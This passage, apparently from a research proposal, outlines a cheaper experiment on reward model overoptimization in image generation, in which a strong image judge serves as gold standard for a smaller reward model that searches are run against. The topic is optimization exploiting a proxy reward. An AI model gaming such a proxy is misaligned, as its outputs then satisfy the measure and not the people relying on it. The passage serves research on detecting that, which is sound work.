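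Researchers could first try a cheaper version using the method of Gao and colleagues. They would treat a strong image judge as the gold standard, train a smaller reward model on its choices, and run all the searches against the smaller model. The judge could then score every image at every step, although its scores would not reveal flaws that both models share.
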